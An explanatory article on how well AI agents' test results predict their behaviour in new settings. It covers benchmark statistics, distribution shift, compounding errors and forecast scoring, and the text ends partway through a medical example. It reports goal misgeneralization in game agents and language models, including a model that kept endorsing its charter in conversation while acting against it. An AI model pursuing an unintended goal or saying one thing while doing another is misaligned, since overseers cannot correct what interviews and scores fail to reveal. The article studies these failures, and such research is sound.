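# How predictable AI agents are in new environments compared with controlled tests

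## What it means to predict an agent, and what a test score promises

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, search the web and control robots. They usually put an agent through controlled tests before releasing it. These tests are fixed sets of tasks in an environment the tester built, with known rules and a set way of scoring. People then use the agent in settings that differ from the test, where it does not always behave as the test led them to expect. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment that researchers at Princeton sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2026, points to a growing number of field reports that describe a gap between agents' test scores and their results in deployment.

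Predictability here means how well a given observer, with given information, can say in advance what an agent will do or whether it will succeed. An engineer who has read a thousand of an agent's logs can foresee failures that will surprise a customer who knows only its average score, so a claim that an agent "is predictable" is incomplete unless it specifies the observer and what they know.

### Models, scaffolds and benchmarks

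Most current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model alone cannot open a file or keep notes from one session to the next, so it relies on surrounding software called a scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) defines scaffolds as the prompts, tools and control logic that let language models carry out such tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also includes memory mechanisms and calls the scaffold a "harness". The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to use one. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to a record of the run and sends the record back to the model. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a step limit.

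A benchmark is a controlled test that many groups run in the same form to compare scores. A benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on software-repair tasks with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%, which might suggest that scaffolds matter less as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the prediction that they would, then ran a controlled comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and the data went against it. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, and at the harder level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

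Changing the scaffold between test and use therefore changes the agent, even if the model stays the same. Safety questionnaires have a similar problem, because testers ask a model what it would do and infer from its answers how an agent built on it will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this inference a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, since it requires behaviour to stay the same despite differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

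### What 500 test tasks guarantee

Suppose an agent, including its scaffold, stays fixed and succeeds on 450 of 500 test tasks, an observed success rate of 90%. The tester wants to know its true rate, meaning the rate over the whole population the 500 tasks came from.

If the test tasks are independent random draws from that population, Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality limits how far the observed rate p̂ is likely to be from the true rate p. With n tasks, the probability that the two differ by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this limit to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.061 for n = 500. So with 95% confidence, the true rate is within about 6 points of the observed one, here between 84% and 96%. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes 2,000 tasks. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online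 textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses a one-sided version and finds that an estimate accurate to within one point requires roughly 15,000 examples. A common approximation based on the bell curve gives 10,000, and at 500 tasks it gives a margin of about 4.5 points instead of 6.

This guarantee holds even if the tester doesn't know how the agent works, which tasks are hard or whether failures are random. But it applies to an average, and it depends on two conditions that benchmarks often don't fully meet. The agent's developers must not have used the test tasks to choose the agent or to improve it. The textbook explains that a tester who compares 20 systems on one test set may be unable to rule out a misleading score for at least one of them. If someone designs a system after seeing earlier scores on a test set, that set is no longer a fresh test of the system.

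The other condition is that later tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks, with the same kinds of situation in the same proportions. Benchmark authors generally write or collect their tasks, and there may be no well-defined population that those tasks represent. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. A single percentage can blur the two. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the selection of questions adds to the uncertainty, and it still assumes the same distribution because it covers only similar questions.

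The 6-point bound no longer applies once the distribution changes, and a bigger test doesn't restore it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which a classifier separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and then the labels swap, so that everything people called a cat is now a dog. The pictures are unchanged, so nothing in them could reveal the swap, and a perfect classifier becomes wrong every time. No guarantee is possible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

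When only some of an agent's later tasks resemble the test, its test performance can still limit its overall success rate to a range. Suppose that 80% of the later tasks resemble the test, where the agent's true success rate is 90%, and that the other 20% are of a kind the test didn't include. The familiar tasks contribute 72 percentage points to the overall success rate. The unfamiliar ones can contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the overall rate is between 72% and 92%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the new tasks, or a reason to think that the agent will treat them like the old ones.

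### Three ways for the setting to change

A distribution shift is a difference between the range of situations in testing and the range in use. For an agent, it helps to identify where the change enters the loop of action and result.

A shift in inputs changes what the agent receives. The textbook describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture. For an agent that uses software tools, the user's wording may change. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote some instructions in colloquial or ambiguous language and added irrelevant detail to others.

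Other shifts change how the environment responds to an action. For a robot, friction or gravity may differ from the simulator's. Lv and colleagues built software equivalents. One tool multiplies by 0.5 during training but by 0.1 in the test, and another returns an empty result without warning. The documentation states the new multiplication rule, so an agent that reads it can adapt, but one that relies on the pattern from training will make a valid request and misjudge the result.

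Finally, the standard of success can change while inputs and responses stay the same. If a test scores a customer-service agent on how many complaints it closes, but an employer cares whether the customers come back, the agent can behave exactly as it did in the test and still fail.

These categories overlap. *RobustRLlib* (2026), which presents a software library for testing agents under shifts, notes that changes in lighting or camera mainly affect observations, whereas moving a goal or an object may also change the environment's responses and the feedback on the task. Moving the goal can also expose an agent that learned to pursue something other than what its designers intended. Some papers use finer divisions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a framework in which a hidden or visible "context" sets the starting situation, the environment's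 responses and the reward. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources of shift. It separates the starting situation from the way the agent observes it, and adds the mechanism that turns a trained agent's choices into executed actions. Changing an agent's scaffold closely resembles a change in that mechanism.

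Such a list is useful for limiting claims of robustness, the ability to keep performing when conditions change. Wibowo and colleagues compared published results and ran their own experiments in small grid worlds. The ranking of methods depended on which component had shifted, and no method was best under every shift. They conclude that strong performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another. Lv and colleagues likewise found that agents with near-perfect scores in an unchanging environment lost performance, to varying degrees, when the environment shifted. Their agents used a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, so the size of those losses is weak evidence of how much the strongest systems would lose.

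### Why acting makes prediction harder

An agent's actions help determine what it encounters next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file at step 5, every later step takes place in a project without that file, and the test may not have included such a project. Lv and colleagues call such shifts "cascading", meaning that a disturbance at one step enters the record on which the agent bases all its later decisions.

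The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over a task of T steps can grow as large as T²ε.

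The square comes from adding up the mistakes that could follow a departure at each step. At every step the learner has a chance ε of leaving the expert's path. Off the path it faces situations the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A departure at the first step then leads to T mistakes, one at the second to T − 1, and so on, so the expected total is about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly εT²/2. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about 5 mistakes. A classifier with the same error rate on 100 separate photographs would make 0.1 mistakes on average.

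Ross and colleagues also showed when the extra loss stops growing with the square of the task's length, T. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra loss is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If a single error is irrecoverable, u can be as large as T, and the extra loss can again grow with T².

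Later work has shown how much depends on the setting:

- *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if the learner can interact with the environment.
- Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that a different measure of training error brings the growth down to linear when the expert is deterministic and the learner applies one shared rule at every step. If the total reward stays on a fixed scale, the dependence on length can vanish.
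- Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, find exponential growth for simple learners whose actions vary continuously, as a robot's do, even in physical systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. More complex learners, such as those that plan several actions at once, can escape it.

An error rate measured along the expert's path is therefore compatible with very different results over a whole task.

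A simpler calculation is often used to estimate an agent's success on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a task can be before success falls to one half. That length is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on a single-step test can mean a tenfold gain in usable length, so a short benchmark can understate progress as well as the risk of failure on long tasks.

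Real agents violate both assumptions. They can notice and correct errors, which helps them, and their errors are not independent. The same average accuracy per step can therefore produce very different shares of flawless runs. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on average could complete up to 99% of its 100-step runs without error if its errors all fall in the same few runs, or none if each run contains exactly one error.

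Sinha and colleagues tested whether a language model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words with number values and asked for a running total as new words arrived, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Then they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents doing the more realistic work of making business decisions, reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. Unlike the experiment with planted errors, this comparison does not separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the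 possible effect of later steps being harder.

How much agents' scores fall on longer tasks also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten openly available models on tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours, giving partial credit for subtasks. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

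### Actions, outcomes and chance

An agent can take so many branching paths that predicting its every move may be hopeless, and it may also be unnecessary. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, give the example of a self-driving car. A passenger needs to foresee whether the car will arrive safely, not each turn of the wheel, and people use such a system partly to leave the choice of actions to it.

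Predicting an agent's outcomes is easier than predicting its actions because many different sequences of actions lead to the same result. But the forecast covers only the outcomes that someone thought to define. A forecast that a car will arrive, for example, doesn't cover whether it runs a red light on the way. Zhou and colleagues address this by including every benefit and drawback that matters, including effects on safety, in the outcome to be predicted. That works for harms people can list beforehand. But an agent with broad access to tools can complete its task in a way that causes a harm nobody listed, and a correct forecast of success would not warn of that harm.

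An agent's failure can be unpredictable because of chance or because the observer lacks information. Zhou and colleagues use the standard terms, aleatoric uncertainty for irreducible chance, such as another driver's sudden swerve, and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance that more data or a better model could reduce, such as not knowing that the route is foggy. Language models add to the chance because they usually pick each word partly at random, so the same agent may take different paths through the same task. Running each task several times under the same conditions helps to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. If the result of a task changes between runs, chance is at work. If each task always gives the same result but some tasks succeed and others fail, the forecaster doesn't know what separates them.

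### Scoring a forecast

Suppose two hypothetical agents each process 90% of invoices correctly, and one invoice in ten is scanned while the rest are typed. The patterned agent handles every typed invoice correctly and fails on every scanned one. The erratic agent fails on a random tenth, whatever the format. Their average scores on a 500-task benchmark would not distinguish them.

A forecaster can be scored on three measures, and the results can differ. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank the tasks that will succeed above those that will fail. The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a lower score is better.

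A forecaster who knows only the average success rate will predict 0.9 every time. For both agents, this forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate successes from failures, and its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A forecaster who knows that the patterned agent fails on scans can predict 1 for typed invoices and 0 for scans, which gives a perfect score of 0. No information about the invoice helps predict the erratic agent's success, so 0.09 is the best score anyone can achieve for that agent.

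| Forecast | Brier score, patterned agent | Brier score, erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every invoice | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 for typed, 0 for scanned | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 for typed, 0.5 for scanned | 0.169 | 0.187 |

The bottom row shows why ranking is not enough. Its forecasts for the patterned agent rank every success above every failure, so discrimination is perfect. But the probabilities are so inaccurate that they score worse than always predicting the average success rate.

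If the inputs shift so that half the invoices are scans, the patterned agent's success rate drops to 50%. The forecaster who still says 0.9 scores 0.41, while the one who knows about the scans still scores 0. The erratic agent still succeeds 90% of the time, because its failures never depended on format. If the employer then installs a tool that converts scans into clean text, the environment's response shifts and the patterned agent succeeds on every invoice. The forecaster with the rule about scans is now wrong about half the invoices and scores 0.5, while the naive forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01. Detailed knowledge of an agent's failures helps predict its behavior in a new setting only if the cause of those failures is still present.

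Real systems mix the two patterns. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about whether logical statements are valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question and more from one question to another. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar case among agents. On a benchmark of retail customer service, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all eight of eight attempts. The second figure would also have been 61% if failures had depended entirely on the task, and about 2% if every attempt at every task had carried the same independent 61% chance of success.

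## Game agents that pursued the wrong goal when the coin moved

The hypothetical invoice agent failed on scans because it lacked a skill. An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal, one that matched the intended goal only in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of it, using agents that play simple video games.

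### The coin experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a game built to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the rules. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles. The level ends when the character collects the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 time steps. Software generates the levels, so new ones are always available for training and testing.

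Langosco and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to make it more likely to choose actions that lead to reward. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. The result held across several training runs with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the other chance elements of training.

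The researchers then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss the coin far less often in the test, and larger percentages reduced the misses further.

A moved coin sometimes lies in the character's path, so even an agent that ignores coins will collect some. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level. It collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. The paper promotes a company's own remedy, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also found that the coin had little effect on their agent, whose average reward hardly changed when they made the coin invisible. The original result was slightly weaker,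 because Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than agents that ignored it completely would have.

In one of the paper's maze experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that lay in a different place in each maze, so it could not use position as a clue. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. Training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on which one its designers intended.

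### How training leaves the goal open

In the original CoinRun training, an agent could learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that heads for the coin or one that heads for the right-hand end of the level. Both policies collect the coin on every training level and earn 10 points. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network only in response to reward, and the reward doesn't favour either policy.

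Something other than the reward must determine which goal the agent learns, perhaps the network's design, its random starting values or how easy each pattern is to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback. Moving right is plausibly easier to learn than recognising a small object and steering towards it. A tester cannot see any of these influences in the reward record.

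Testing the agent on more levels with the coin at the end would not have revealed that it was pursuing the wrong goal. The agent would have scored high, and Hoeffding's guarantee would not have covered levels with the coin elsewhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with the wrong goal can pass as fully trained even if the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in some training levels. Suppose the goals differ in a share α of the levels, and the reward is scaled so that each level is worth between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal does as well as possible on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each level where the goals differ, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, for example, the average is at most 0.01 too low. Real training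 stops a little short of the best possible reward, say within ε of it, so this agent can pass as fully trained if α is no larger than ε.

The theorem states that training could produce such an agent, but doesn't establish how likely that is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similarly worded lemma for training environments in general: if an environment is ambiguous between goals, training in it may result in goal misgeneralization.

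### Lost skill and misdirected skill

In a talk on the CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues compared two ways to make the same agent fail. The agent could no longer play when the contrast of the image was changed. Moving the coin left it able to play but revealed that it had learned the wrong goal.

A character that dies at the first obstacle scores 0, and so does one that crosses the whole level but stops at the far wall without the coin. Averages don't distinguish these failures either. Someone who saw only the 59.13% might conclude that the agent was good enough to finish about three levels in five, and might give it more practice with obstacles, which would make it better at reaching the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a similar problem applies to agents that plan ahead using a model of their environment. Improving the model would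 usually make such an agent more competent, but it would also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal if what it learned about reward is biased.

A tester who records where the character ends up can immediately tell the two failures apart. The tester can also predict the agent's behaviour well, because the agent will run right wherever the coin is.

An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can also do more damage than one that has lost its skill. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a bot partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and an agent that does nothing useful in this game usually scores 0 or 1. When they replaced the partner with a bot that visited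 the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its inputs included the reward it had just received.

In another of their experiments, only the agent's own actions changed the environment. The agent earned points by collecting apples in a small grid world where monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. The researchers then let it run for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely met in training, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

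### Equal scores, different models

The CoinRun result is an example of a wider problem that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) had already described. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Those models may behave differently when the distribution changes.

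Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so early case counts fit both pairs equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious can settle which forecast is right, but more early case counts cannot.

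D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one requirement. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the standard test poorly predicted its rank on the stress tests. Larger classifiers trained on far more images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, but their results still varied much more there than on the standard test.

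The problem extended to calibration. Two models for detecting diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their seeds, had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training but markedly different calibration on a fifth.

How these classifiers handled pixelated pictures varied by chance from one trained copy to the next, so a tester would have to examine every copy. The CoinRun agents were more predictable because training favoured the same wrong goal from run to run. A tester who had studied one agent could have anticipated the others.

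Shah and colleagues also found an example in a language model without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknown values, and the model's lines were questions about both values, followed by the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The instructions said to answer once all values were known, but in every sample dialogue at least one question came before the answer.

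### More varied training and its limits

The obvious remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and the unintended one require different actions. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the test. The remedy worked less well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they scattered the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agent improved as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

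The 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In three maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

The proposed alternative uses regret, the gap between the best reward available on a level and the reward the agent actually got. Software estimates the regret on each level and trains the agent more often on levels where it is high. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the rare levels that separate the two goals come up more often. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the generated levels were of this kind. The strongest version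 worked in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which real tasks seldom allow. When the software had to estimate the best possible reward in the most complex game, the same method did worse than ordinary training.

Both approaches require designers to create situations that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, and to reward the right behaviour in them. Shah and colleagues see the main difficulty as anticipating which kinds of variety are relevant, because countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They give the hypothetical example of a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking them after its user starts to prefer video calls.

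Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose between two candidate goals. Their system produced these goals from images of 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward in those levels. The person picked the right goal, and after further training towards it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This method works only if developers can observe the new setting before they rely on the agent.

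### Tests on language models

None of these experiments shows how often goal misgeneralization occurs in practice. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate the problem, but recent work has tested whether similar effects occur in language models, including ones that act as agents.

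In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is the useful tool. In one experiment, they put an irrelevant tag that looked like a web index label in front of every factual question. Then they put the tag in front of school mathematics problems that need no search.

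| Training | Searches without tag | Searches with tag | Accuracy without tag | Accuracy with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on factual questions | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Same, plus a penalty for needless tool use | 0.2% | 0.2% | 88.8% | 92.8% |

The tag raised the search rate by 39 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a test that scored only the answers would have shown little change. Another cue, an instruction about formatting the answer, lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The remedy in the bottom row used a second language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary.

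The agents formed this habit only with the tool they had learned to use well. The mathematics problems carried tags that suggested programming, but these tags did not lead the agents to use Python needlessly on similar factual questions, and the agents had made little progress at mathematics during training. This fits Langosco and colleagues' view that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. It also suggests that agents may become more prone to such errors as they improve, though the evidence comes from small synthetic training sets, and a needless search is closer to a bad habit than to a wrong goal.

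Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied an ambiguity closer to the one in CoinRun. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter of fair-allocation rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers first "midtrained" the models on documents that described dispatchers following one principle or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after midtraining on documents about profit.

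That influence weakened sharply when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. In CoinRun, a similar share of informative levels had corrected the agent's goal, but here it overturned the goal the researchers had tried to instil, because the other 98% of examples favoured neither principle. In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

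The evidence on midtraining as a remedy is mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that it substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents. In a toy example, they trained two models on the same statements of preference about cheese. One came to favour affordable things and the other American things, depending on which documents each had been trained on first. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after a model was trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Baines and colleagues found that the effects transferred only partly to charter rules that the fine-tuning examples had not demonstrated, with compliance rising from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Their main experiments, mostly with one training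 run per condition, tested single decisions in one simple invented world, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

### Whether an agent has a goal at all

"Get the coin" and "go right" are people's descriptions of a network that outputs button presses. A sceptic can object that the network has no goal, and that an observer can always invent one to fit its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain their results. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. To check, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

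The same experiment partly supports the sceptic. The system's "critic", a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic therefore fitted the goal "go to the wall" while another part of the system fitted "go right", so it is hard to say what goal the whole system had.

Shah and colleagues reply that their definition requires no inner desire or stored representation of a goal. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the agent performs that task well there. They take this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as if it had goals to predict what it will do. On this view, a goal is a hypothesis about behaviour that can turn out to be wrong. If the agent's goal had been to go to the wall, it should have stopped at the permeable wall, but it didn't.

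Langosco and colleagues also calculated the probability that a path through a small grid was aimed at a particular square rather than produced by fixed reactions to whatever lay ahead. The probability was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers had scripted these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

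This defence makes "goal" useful for prediction, but it doesn't identify a single goal, since the same past behaviour can fit goals that call for different choices later. Some researchers therefore look for evidence beyond the score. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to measure a model's abilities, then checks whether the model uses them on the full task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents and argues for examining their internal workings as well as their behaviour. The study found that a language-model agent moving around a grid had a rough internal map of its position and the target, and that its actions broadly agreed with the map.

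A model's written reasoning is a less dependable guide to its behavior. Baines and colleagues found that a model trained on the charter documents often used the charter's concepts to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

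## What observed behaviour can prove about later choices

In CoinRun, the permeable wall let researchers test two guesses about the agent's goal against each other. An observer who has watched an agent in only one environment has no such test, and must infer the agent's goal and how it represents the world to predict what it would do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated which later choices such an observer could exclude with certainty under generous conditions, including unlimited data.

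One approach builds on Dennett's intentional stance. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears might act as the climate changes, without knowing what happens in the bear's head. But more than one description can fit the same behaviour. A bear that responds to cold and a bear that responds to short days would behave alike until winters became warm.

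### Causal models and interventions

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's picture of the world as a structural causal model. This is a list of variables, with a rule for computing each one from other variables and hidden factors. The model also gives the probabilities of the hidden factors.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Its effect can differ from what a simple comparison suggests. Suppose fit people tend to have healthy blood pressure and to recover faster from a disease. Patients with healthy blood pressure will then recover faster on average, but a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure doesn't make anyone fit, so it may help less than the comparison suggests.

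The analysis rests on two main assumptions about the agent. First, the agent always makes the choice with the highest expected utility according to its own world model, where utility is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see. Second, the agent is "grounded", meaning its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows each choice in the training environment. The observer knows these probabilities too, from watching the agent try every choice many times. As long as nothing changes, the observer can calculate what the agent will choose.

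After a change, an agent is weakly predictable in a situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its choices, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a choice, the observer must show that some alternative is better in every world model that fits the training data. Weak predictability can be enough for a safety guarantee if the observer can rule out the dangerous choices.

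### Two world models that fit the same patients

In the paper's main example, a medical agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and blood pressure is also either 0 or 1. Hidden factors such as fitness and attitudes to health divide the patients into five equally common cases. The observer can't see which case a patient belongs to and learns only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment.

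The table gives the outcomes in training and the outcomes two world models predict if a second drug sets every patient's blood pressure to 1. Each pair of numbers gives the result of treatment 0 first, then the result of treatment 1.

| Case | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | Model A, pressure set to 1 | Model B, pressure set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
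| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

In training, treatment 1 succeeds with 60% of patients and treatment 0 with 40%. Among patients whose blood pressure is 1, treatment 1 always succeeds, while treatment 0 succeeds half the time. An observer might therefore expect the agent to choose treatment 1 when the new drug gives everyone a blood pressure of 1.

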